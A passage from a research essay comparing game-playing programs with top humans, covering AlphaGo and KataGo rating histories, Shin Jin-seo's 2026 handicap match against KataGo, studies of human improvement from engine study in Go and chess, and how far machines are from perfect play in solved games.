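| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games against professionals around New Year 2017, beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, announced October 2017 | 5185 |

AlphaGo Fan had two neural networks. One suggested moves and learned first from human experts' games, then from self-play. The other estimated who would win, and the search combined that estimate with the results of quick simulated games. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and better training data. Its network for estimating the winner learned from games played by the full program, including its search, while AlphaGo Fan's learned from weaker games between copies of the move-suggesting network.

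The jump to AlphaGo Master was the largest, at 1,119 points. DeepMind merged the two networks into one and gave it a residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the previous block's output, so that much deeper networks can learn. DeepMind tested the two changes separately and credited each with about 600 points. Master still started from human games, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from its own games, as AlphaZero later did for chess. It also dropped the quick simulated games.

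AlphaGo gained about 120 rating points a month between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and it improved at about the same rate between the Lee match and Master's online games. Passing the best humans did not visibly change the pace. The last gain was slower, at 327 points in about nine months, and DeepMind then stopped developing AlphaGo.

Direct matches support the ratings. The 89–11 result that Grace cited is close to the score expected from a 327-point lead. An earlier version of Zero, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A program with a 600-point lead would win all 100 games only about one time in 20, so the real lead was probably larger.

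The link to human ratings is weaker. DeepMind included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because self-play would otherwise have made its ratings unrealistically high. Each match had only five games, and the ratings above AlphaGo Lee's come from games between programs.

### KataGo's training runs

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so the longest public record since 2017 is for KataGo, a free program by programmer and amateur Go player David Wu. KataGo learns by self-play, like AlphaZero, but needs much less computing power. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained that DeepMind had deliberately avoided improvements specific to Go, which left many easy ones for others to find.

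Each layer of AlphaZero's network passed information only between nearby points, so information took many layers to cross the board. Wu let the network summarise the whole board within a single layer, which helps because the right move in one corner can depend on stones in another. He also trained on fewer positions from each game and had KataGo play more games, because a game provides feedback on many moves but has only one winner.

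KataGo's history page describes three early training runs. The first lasted seven days in February 2019 and produced a program that was "just barely superhuman". The second ran for 19 days in May and June 2019 and passed the first after three and a half days. The third, from December 2019 to June 2020, passed the second within two weeks and continued for 157 training days, mostly on 46 graphics processors.

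Wu rated networks from the second and third runs in one pool, giving each the same number of search steps per move. The second run's networks were rated −476 after 1.75 days and 327 after 7.5 days, so "just barely superhuman" must lie between those ratings. The table therefore shows only progress above the human level.

| Training days, third run | Best rating, start to end | Gain per doubling of training time |
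|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 15.5 | 512 to 959 | 427 |
| 15.5 to 38.5 | 959 to 1293 | 254 |
| 38.5 to 78 | 1293 to 1554 | 256 |
| 78 to 157 | 1554 to 1919 | 362 |

Rating gains fell from 56 points a day in the second week to about 3 a day between days 78 and 117. Gains per doubling of training time fell early but then stayed fairly steady, partly because larger networks, which use more computing power for each search step, replaced smaller ones around day 40.

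The last row spans a four-week plateau that it doesn't show. The best rating was 1687 on day 117 and 1690 on day 145, though Wu was experimenting with outside data during those weeks. He then cut the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the network after each batch of examples. Large adjustments speed up learning but also keep moving the network away from its best settings. After two cuts, the rating rose by 229 points in less than two weeks, so the plateau was weak evidence that the program was near the limits of Go.

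### The public run and its rating graph

Since 28 November 2020, volunteers have continued KataGo's training on their own computers. By September 2026, more than 1,500 of them had contributed 106 million training games, according to KataGo's training site. A larger network took over self-play in January 2022, and a new design in 2023 was about as strong but faster. In 2022 the developers also changed the search so that it examines a position only once when different move orders lead to it. According to KataGo's release notes, this added between zero and nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and the time per move.

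An even larger network followed in 2024. It was slower, but in users' tests it was stronger than its predecessor with equal time. In April 2026 the company ZhiziGo helped supply another large network. On 29 July KataGo gained support for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The developers described the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks, but suspected that a training problem was still limiting their performance.

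The site's rating graph is a poor measure of how fast KataGo improved over these years because it compares networks at equal numbers of search steps, which gives slower networks more computing time. By the site's estimate, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so a new network that takes twice as long per step needs a rating that much higher to match the old one in a timed game. KataGo clearly kept improving, since several of the new designs were also better at equal time, but the slope of the graph combines this improvement with the growth in network size.

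The height of the graph means even less. A post in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* gives a rating of about 13,227 for one network from the public run. That network had the same size and design as one rated 1919 at the end of the private run, but the two scales have different zero points. Self-play produces such high numbers because networks improve very quickly at first, each beating the last by a wide margin, and the rating system adds up all the margins, including any exaggeration in them.

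KataGo's rating of 13,227 cannot be meaningfully compared with human ratings, because no human has played in its rating pool. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program with an estimated rating of 3877 on goratings.org, which rates professional players, as just short of superhuman. If KataGo's rating were on that scale, the best human would score about one point in 10²³ games against it. According to Wu's history page, even within KataGo's pool, a 400-point lead may not produce exactly ten wins for each loss.

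### What a handicap stone is worth

Black has an advantage in Go from moving first, so White receives extra points called komi. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* in August 2026, says the fair amount is now thought to be about 7.5 points.

In a two-stone handicap game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White usually receives only half a point of komi. Morse counts this as an advantage of one and a half moves, or about 18 to 18.5 points. Elsewhere he values a full stone at about 14 points, which would make the advantage a little larger, so these conversions are approximate.

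A head start in points is easier to interpret than a missing knight in chess, because points decide who wins a Go game. A Black player who starts a two-stone game 18.5 points ahead and wins by 4.5 has lost 14 points to the opponent.

### Professionals against programs

Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second on even terms and lost the third with two stones, The Korea Times reported in *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game*. Smith (2019) noted in *Human vs AI handicap go* that the handicap games seemed to include komi. If HanDol received the usual 7.5 points of komi, Lee's head start was only about 11.5 points.

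Since then, professionals have played many casual online games against the program FineArt, which gives them two stones, with one minute per move. Morse says FineArt wins about 90% of these games, or slightly fewer against the very best players.

Ordinary professionals may need more than two stones. In the forum thread *Code Name*, the user xela (2026) expected a fair handicap to be three or four stones, based on the professional Nakane's 2024 games against KataGo. The thread was about an event on 14 April 2026, where professionals played an AI program with five minutes each plus three 30-second periods. The organisers adjusted the handicap after each game.

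| Stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

These games suggest a gap of four or five stones at that speed, but there were only seven, and xela could not identify the players.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

When Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in July 2026, he had five hours per game plus one 30-second period. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). The rules also barred KataGo from calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). That newspaper put Shin's head start at about 17 points, while other sources put it at 18.5.

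| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

이 (2026) reported the first game in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, and 천 (2026) reported the last in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. Shin began every game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. In the first game, KataGo's opening move was so strange that he expected it to play for tricks, and he became too cautious. He later became too aggressive and started a fight in the centre. His winning chances began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

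Shin changed his approach for the second game by steering the lower right corner into a known sequence that lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 160 he cut off some white stones in the centre. His lead grew from 6 points to 8, but his estimated chance of winning slipped from 99% to 98% because the position had become more complicated. That estimate later fell as low as 89% before he settled the fight.

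The third game had no major battle. Shin built up the upper side and centre from move 80 and turned his strength there into territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Before the match, most insiders would have considered one win a success.

### Why the ratings and the stones seem to disagree

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and KataGo's third run ended at least 1,600 points above "just barely superhuman". If the best human is rated about 3877 on DeepMind's scale, that player should win roughly one in 1,900 even games against AlphaGo Zero.

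The match lasted only three games, so Shin's two wins are statistically compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99%. If he had the same 10% chance in each game that professionals have against FineArt, he would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time. A 10% chance is therefore unlikely for Shin under these conditions, but the result doesn't show that two stones is the fair handicap.

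Shin gave up 14 points in the second game and only 7 in the third, which is about the value of komi. Taken literally, the margin in the third game suggests he could have come close with Black in an even game without komi. Morse pointed this out but didn't believe it, since a player who is well ahead can choose safe moves that give up points. Using only the two wins would also leave out the game in which Shin lost his whole lead.

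Inflated ratings account for some of the mismatch. Larry Kaufman found that rating gaps between chess engines shrank by about a third when he measured them against a different kind of opponent. A similar correction would still leave AlphaGo Zero more than 900 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero's 100–0 win over Lee makes a much smaller lead unlikely.

Human players have also improved since 2016, partly by studying with programs. Morse considers Shin the strongest player in history by a clear margin, which helps explain why Shin did better than other professionals. But most of the others still lose to FineArt even when given two stones, so human improvement has not closed the gap.

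The time limits favoured Shin. KataGo had at most 48 minutes for its roughly 145 moves in the 290-move game. Giving it Shin's five hours would have meant 2.6 more doublings of its thinking time, which would have added 400 to 660 rating points by the training site's estimate. The gain would probably have been smaller, because that estimate comes from games with only hundreds of search steps per move, and extra search usually helps less when a program already searches a lot. Shin's own five hours may have mattered more than KataGo's lack of time. Professionals do much worse in fast handicap games, though those games involved different players and programs.

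KataGo's settings were probably a bigger disadvantage. KataGo has a mode for games in which it gives stones. The developers trained this mode by having a version with a large search play one with a small search, so that the network learned which risky moves a weaker opponent fails to punish. The mode was reportedly off during the match, although KataGo's odd opening move in the first game made Morse suspect it was on. In normal mode, KataGo's search assumes that the opponent plays as well as KataGo does, so it had no reason to avoid the long sequence in the second game that Shin had memorised. A human opponent might have tried to prevent that sequence. In chess, special training for odds games made Leela much more successful against grandmasters, but nobody has yet tested an equally specialised Go program against Shin.

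Even without any of these effects, a huge Elo lead and a two-stone handicap can describe the same gap. Elo depends on how often the stronger side wins, and stones measure how many points it gains. A simple model connects them:

P(human wins) = Φ((h − m) / s)

Here h is the human's head start in points, m is the average points the human loses to the program during a game, and s is the standard deviation of that loss. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose m is 15 and s is 6. In an even game with fair komi, h is 0 and the human wins 0.6% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 880. With a head start of 18.5 points, the same human wins 72% of the time.

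Between two programs, a few points can be worth even more Elo. If one gains an average of 2 points per game and s is 10, it wins 58% of games, for a lead of 56 Elo points. If both play so consistently that s is only 1, it wins 98% of games with the same 2-point average, for a lead of about 650. Morse describes top programs as barely beating one another, through errors of a fraction of a point, which fits the second case better. These values of m and s are only illustrative, but they show how a program could gain hundreds of Elo points while adding little to the handicap it can give.

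Limited headroom would have the same effect, because a program that already loses few points to perfect play can't gain many more. Morse thinks a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, and perhaps by no more than 7. That is an expert's guess, but it fits a remark attributed to Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century. A poster in xela's thread claimed he said that he would be unsure of beating God with two stones but quite sure with three.

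The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. According to Morse, they may keep the handicap at two stones next time but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it calculate during Shin's turns. If Shin lost heavily under those conditions, it would suggest that the gap was only two stones in 2026 more because of KataGo's settings than because there is little room to play better than the best humans.

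## How much human players improved by studying with machines

Professional Go players and chess grandmasters now study with programs far stronger than they are, so the best humans today may play better than the ones machines first beat. If so, the gap between machines and humans has grown by less than the machines have improved.

Human ratings can't show how much players improved by studying with machines, because ratings measure only the differences between players. If studying with engines makes every player 200 points stronger, no rating changes. Ratings also drift as players enter and leave the pool. Carlsen's peak rating is 31 points above Kasparov's, set 15 years earlier, but this could reflect better play, drift or a larger lead over his contemporaries. The same problem affects Go, where no human has a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism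 to superhuman AI*. To compare players from different decades, researchers use a strong program to grade the moves in their games.

### Professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move KataGo preferred. The researchers defined decision quality, with win rates in percent, as

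100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

A player scores 100 for choosing KataGo's move, and 97 for a move that leaves a 52% chance of winning when KataGo's would have left 55%. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learned from AI mainly in that phase.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose. After superhuman programs arrived, ordinary moves scored 0.60 points higher than before.

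The researchers also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move at which the sequence of moves no longer matched any earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departs at move 10 therefore has a novelty of 50. Novelty rose sharply after 2016–2017, and the novel moves also improved, from 0.61 points worse than other moves to 0.09 points worse.

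Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play by encouraging players to try new moves. But their definition counts only one novel move per game. That move's extra improvement of 0.52 points adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. Novelty could explain much of the overall gain only if it led to positions where players also chose better later moves.

### AlphaGo's games and open-source programs

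After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its games but could not use the program. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap between human moves and an AI program's choices barely narrowed after the Lee match, but narrowed clearly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Players could enter any position into Leela Zero and see its candidate moves, each move's estimated chance of winning and the predicted continuation.

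Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service served as a comparison group because they had little access to the new programs. Their moves showed significant improvement in only one month. However, they could play in at most one tournament a month, so there were fewer games to judge them by, and lack of practice may also have held them back.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero to grade professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. They put the turning point at February 2017, when an older program called Leela adopted methods like AlphaGo's. Before then, over the first 30 moves of a game, each professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterward, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%.

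The two dates conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gain in Choi and colleagues' fitted trend came after Leela Zero's release. The gain was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after Leela's update and grew by about 0.12 points a quarter. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. This suggests that the new programs helped because they were stronger than the players, not just because they were always available to practise with.

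### Memorised openings

The improvement may be mostly memorisation. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player argues that professionals have learned the opening sequences that Go programs play most often but have not improved in the later phase that decides most games.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.

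The critic replies that Go players memorise local sequences, called joseki, for the corners and sides, rather than whole-board positions. The corners and sides hardly affect one another early in the game. In one of the critic's practice games, the full sequence of moves matched no game in a database of 80,000 by move 7, but both players were still using memorised local patterns at move 36. Many early moves are also almost equally good, so a player can depart from the program's first choice and still be following a pattern learned from it. These objections are strong, so the tests don't rule out memorisation.

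In all the evidence, the gains come early in the game. Shin and colleagues found them in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game, and none after that. The critic puts the limit at move 60 of the game, which seems too early on these figures. In Choi and colleagues' data, players under 27 improved more than older players, by an extra 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of the game but only 0.050 over the first 180. The extra gain therefore averages only about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180.

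Part of this decline may come from measuring play by win rate. Once a player has a 90% chance of winning, even a mistake that loses several points may barely change that chance. Players could therefore have improved late in the game without the studies detecting it.

### Elite chess players from 1985 to 2021

Computers helped chess players in two waves. In the late 1990s, home computers began to run engines strong enough to help grandmasters, and the internet gave players everywhere access to large collections of games. In the late 2010s, engines based on neural networks followed.

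Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for the effects of both waves in 11.6 million moves. For each year they took the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. About half the moves were by these players and the rest by their opponents. The researchers used only tournament games at normal time limits and left out the first ten moves, which elite players usually know by heart, and all moves after the 60th.

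Stockfish 16 graded each move after searching 15 half-moves deep. That is shallow for Stockfish, so it was weaker here than its usual rating suggests. The main measure, accuracy, gives little weight to mistakes in games that are already won or lost.

The top players' accuracy was flat until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. It rose only about 2% between 1995 and 2010. Bilalić and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues, which covered only world champions and their opponents and found a gain of more than 8% in how often they chose the engine's move. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when they could benefit from both engines and the internet.

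The second wave had no visible effect on the best players. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than in 2012–2013. The accuracy of top players and juniors fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and online tournaments during the pandemic may have contributed.

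It is hard to say how much of the earlier gain engines caused. The top players' accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, but two things that rise over several decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. Unlike the Korean study, this one had no group without access to the programs. The figures may also understate human progress, because stronger opponents create more difficult positions, so a player who stays equally accurate against them has improved.

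The gains look larger in Go than in chess partly because the studies measured different phases of the game. The Go studies concentrated on the opening, where most of the improvement occurred, while the chess study left out the first ten moves. Go players also had more to learn, because the best Go programs before AlphaGo were far weaker than professionals. Chess engines had already been useful to grandmasters for about two decades when AlphaZero appeared.

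### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to directly teach top players chess ideas that AlphaZero used but humans did not. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games, then chose positions that illustrated them.

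*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* reports a study of four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

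If each stage contained a third of the puzzles, the four grandmasters together solved 13 out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only a few times in a hundred. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have improved partly by learning to predict its moves. The results suggest that top players can learn something from AlphaZero quickly, but not that they would win more games.

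### The problem with using an engine as the judge

When an engine grades human play, a player who chooses the engine's top move gets the maximum score, even if the engine is wrong. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but a small error makes the engine estimate a 50% chance of winning after one and 49% after the other. A player who used to choose the second move and now copies the engine's choice appears to improve by one percentage point without getting any stronger. That is more than the average gain in either of the large Go studies.

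Professionals study with the same kinds of program that researchers use to grade them, which is a concern when interpreting the grades. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how professionals' moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that "optimal" in their study meant the best move the program could find, which might not be the best possible.

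Professionals probably did improve, however. Choi and colleagues found that errors, defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, became 34% less common. Mistakes that large are less likely to be differences in taste. Younger players, who improved more by the program's grading, also raised their winning rate against older players from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluations, though some of this rise may have come from younger players gaining experience.

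### How much of the margin human improvement explains

The Go gains are small when converted into points on the board. On the critic's home computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5, so early in the game one point on the board changes the chance of winning by about 16 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.76 percentage points per move over a player's first 15 moves, which adds up to 11 percentage points, or 0.7 points on the board. Shin and colleagues found a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move, which adds up to about 1.1 points on the board over a player's first 30 moves. If that rate continued through each player's first 50 moves, the total would be only about 2 points, compared with about 14 for a handicap stone.

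Game results give a higher estimate. Younger players' winning rate against older ones rose by the equivalent of 38 Elo points. The improvement among all professionals was about three to four times the extra improvement among younger players, which suggests a total of 100 to 150 points. This is probably too high, since Choi and colleagues could attribute only about a fifth of the younger players' better results to the quality of their early moves. Even 150 points is only about a tenth of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

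These are averages, and the data end in 2021. The best players may have improved more since then, but up to 2019 the top tenth of professionals had gained slightly less than the weakest. An improvement of 2 points was also too small to decide either of Shin Jin-seo's wins against KataGo, since he won the closer game by 4.5 points.

Human improvement matters even less in chess. Even if the whole 31-point rise in the human record came from better play, it would equal only about 5% of the 656 points engines gained on the Swedish list between 2006 and 2020. The best players' accuracy also stopped rising in the early 2010s, so the machines account for nearly all the later change in the margin, including their better results in odds matches.

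## Measuring machines against perfect play

Since human players improved only a little, the machines' lead over them depends mainly on how much further the machines could improve. In a few games, researchers can calculate perfect play or measure how far players are from it. These games show how far the best humans were from perfect play, and whether machines' progress slowed near the human level or only when there was no room left to improve.

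### What it means to solve a game

In a two-player game without luck or hidden information, every position has a fixed value for the player to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, if neither side makes a mistake from then on. The value of a finished game is its result. For any other position p,

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q), over all positions q that one legal move can reach

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. Given enough time and storage, working backwards from finished games gives the value of every position.

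A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that guarantees that value against any replies. A strong solution gives the value and the best move for every position that legal play can reach. The difference matters when an opponent makes a mistake. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) explains that a strategy that always draws a drawn game is a weak solution even if it misses wins that the opponent allows.

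Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because the best humans already play it perfectly. It has only a few thousand positions, perfect play leads to a draw, and any careful adult can learn never to lose. No program can do better than draw with the best humans, so a graph of programs' results would go flat at the human level because the game allows no better play.

### Checkers: a champion close to the ceiling

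Marion Tinsley, who dominated checkers from 1950 until the 1990s, lost seven games in his last 45 years, according to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996). Two of those losses came in a 1992 match against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta. Tinsley won the match with four wins and 33 draws. In a 1990 game, he told Schaeffer that Chinook would regret its tenth move. Chinook's search rated its own position as better, and it would have had to look 60 moves ahead to find that the move lost.

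Tinsley withdrew from a 1994 rematch after six draws because he was ill, and he died the next year. By then Chinook's official rating was 2712, 80 points above the best living human.

Seven losses may understate Tinsley's mistakes, because a player who makes a losing move can still escape defeat if the opponent doesn't see how to punish it. Other champions certainly made losing moves. In 1994 Chinook won three games against Derek Oldbury, who then held the official world title, after calculating in each that perfect play would lead to a draw.

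In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Working backward from finished games, they calculated the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the forward search covered only about 10¹⁴, because the proof needed only one good reply to each opposing move.

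Checkers is only weakly solved, and ordinary checkers programs continued to be developed after the solution. A passage quoted in the discussion of Uski (2025), in *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, ranks a later program, Nemesis, far above Chinook, and the last hand-tuned versions of Cake and KingsRow far above Nemesis. Programs that learned their evaluation functions then improved on those versions.

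These gains hardly show in slow games. One 624-game match between programs ended with three wins, one loss and 620 draws, a lead of about 1 Elo point. The differences are larger at a fifth of a second per move. 3DKingdoms' *GuiNN Checkers 2.06* reports that version 2.04 beat an early version by 145 points, and that version 2.06 beat 2.04 by 27, with 6,264 draws in 8,000 games. Checkers programs have therefore kept improving for about 30 years after passing the best humans, mostly by finding good moves faster.

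### Othello: a bigger gap and a later proof

In August 1997 the program Logistello beat the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) gives the scores of the first three games as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. Perfect play by both sides leads to a tie, so Murakami's mistakes must have lost him at least 32, 32 and 12 discs in those games, plus any that Logistello gave back through its own mistakes. Tinsley had come much closer to perfect play in checkers.

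Takizawa (2023) proved the tie 26 years later in *Othello is Solved*. He used a modified version of the program Edax to evaluate about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, a tiny fraction of Othello's roughly 10²⁸. Much of the work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, because a proof can't rely on an evaluation function even when the answer looks obvious.

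Takizawa's program can't lose from the starting position, but it may fail to punish a blunder. In the later paper he defined the semi-strong solution, a level between weak and strong that gives the exact value and best reply after any series of mistakes by the opponent. He has produced one for Othello on a 6×6 board. The full game still lacks one, and programmers are still working on its evaluation functions. *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale Deep Learning on Othello* (Yamana and Hoshino, 2026) presents a more compact design.

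Humans can now occasionally play perfectly from memory. At the 2025 world championship, Yusuke Takanashi and Shiku Shimomura drew a game in which a computer found no mistake by either player. Plowman (2025), in *The Catch-22 Perfect Storm*, suspects that both had prepared the same line to the last move. Once they were deep into that line, any departure risked losing.

When a game is a draw under perfect play, two perfect players can get very different results against the same human. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that uses the value of every position in that board game to find the moves that keep the draw, then chooses those that make the draw hardest for its opponent to hold. Its opponents almost always made a mistake.

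### Poker and backgammon

Poker has hidden cards and luck, so positions have no fixed win, draw or loss. Researchers instead measure a strategy's exploitability, which is the average amount it loses per hand to an opponent who knows the strategy completely and plays the best possible reply. In a two-player game where the players alternate seats, perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2008 Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, beat a group of professionals with three wins, two losses and a tie, but it was still far from perfect play. Researchers later calculated that its strategies could lose more than 200 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, compared with 750 for someone who folds every hand.

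In 2015 the same research group presented Cepheus, which had an exploitability of just under 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand. It had learned by playing against itself and repeatedly shifting towards the actions that would have earned more. The researchers called the game essentially solved, because a lifetime of play would be too short for anyone to detect so small a loss. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play 61 million hands. Results of single hands vary by about 5 big blinds, so the average over all those hands would still have a standard error of 0.64 thousandths of a big blind.

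Exploitability fell by more than 99% in the seven years after Polaris's victory. Nobody can write down a professional's whole strategy, so the human players' exploitability is unknown. Their loss to Polaris proves only that neither side was fully exploiting the other, not that the humans were more exploitable.

In backgammon, which has dice but no hidden cards, players measure skill by the average value they lose per decision. The program eXtreme Gammon multiplies this loss by 500 to get a "performance rating", where lower is better. The best humans average about 3, so they lose an average of 0.006 of the game's basic stake per decision. This loss is small, but eXtreme Gammon is itself imperfect, so the true distance to perfect play may be larger.

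A backgammon program beat the world champion in a short match in 1979, helped by lucky dice rolls. Programs that learned from self-play reached the level of the best humans in the 1990s, and later ones made fewer mistakes when testers checked their choices against thousands of simulated games. The earlier programs already lost so little per move through mistakes that these improvements could hardly change match results, which depend mostly on the dice.

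### What chess endgame tables reveal

Perfect play in chess is known only near the end of the game. To build an endgame table, a program marks every checkmate with a given set of pieces, then every position where a player can checkmate in one move, and keeps working backwards. Any position it never marks as won or lost is a draw.

Even small endgame tables surprised experts. Players believed that a king and rook defending against a king and queen had to stay close together. The tables showed that the rook could often leave the king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this endgame against his table within the 50 moves the rules allow. Regan reports that Browne failed, studied the endgame, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second try. With seven pieces on the board, the longest forced win takes 545 moves, and many wins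 are probably too subtle for any human to carry out.

Engines without tables also misjudge endgames. In one of Regan's seven-piece examples, ordinary evaluation puts White one or two pawns ahead in a drawn position. A sequence of captures seems to leave White six or seven pawns ahead, but a quiet king move then attacks two pieces at once and wins one back. An engine that stops searching just before that move badly overrates White's position.

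Modern engines search past most such traps. Endgame tables added very little to Stockfish 15's rating, so by 2022 the engine rarely lost points through mistakes that the tables could correct. This doesn't show that it played the opening and middlegame equally well.

Only much smaller versions of chess have been completely solved. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a proof, short enough for a person to check, that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw. It also identifies openings that Stockfish evaluated incorrectly.

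### The highest possible chess rating

Nearly everyone expects full chess to be a draw too. If it is, Regan's argument about draws implies that a perfect player could be rated only so far above an engine that sometimes draws against it. Regan adds that the engine might have to vary its moves at random, sometimes choosing slightly worse ones, so the opponent can't prepare for a predictable weakness.

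The limit this argument gives depends on a guess about how often the engine would draw against a perfect player. Leela led the final Swedish rating list at 3586. If it drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's rating would be 3777, or 3621 if Leela drew 90%.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, puts the limit on chess ratings at about 4000. He argues that a player of that strength could force a draw in any game, so a stronger opponent would have no way to gain points. The article consists largely of a conversation with ChatGPT and offers no calculation for the number. Around 2010, one of its readers had calculated a limit of about 3800 by extrapolating how the share of draws rose with engines' ratings and thinking time. He now thinks 3700 is more likely.

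There is a good case that ratings have some limit, but none of these numbers means much unless it is tied to a specific rating list, because Stockfish 18 is already above 4000 on one of CCRL's lists.

### How draws hide mistakes

Uski reported in December 2025 that top engines gained only 3 to 5 points from doubling the number of processor cores, and asked whether chess would be solved when the gain reached zero. In correspondence chess, players may use engines and have days for each move. Jef Kaan, who follows it, said in the same discussion that its top games already all end in draws if players enter the engine's first choice. He took this as a sign that engines had reached the limit, but gave no tournament figures.

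Another poster, Ajedrecista, objected that top checkers programs had also drawn every game for years, until better programs beat them. Stockfish's last versions without a neural network drew most of their games against themselves, yet later versions beat them. Two engines can draw even when one makes a losing mistake, if the other fails to punish it.

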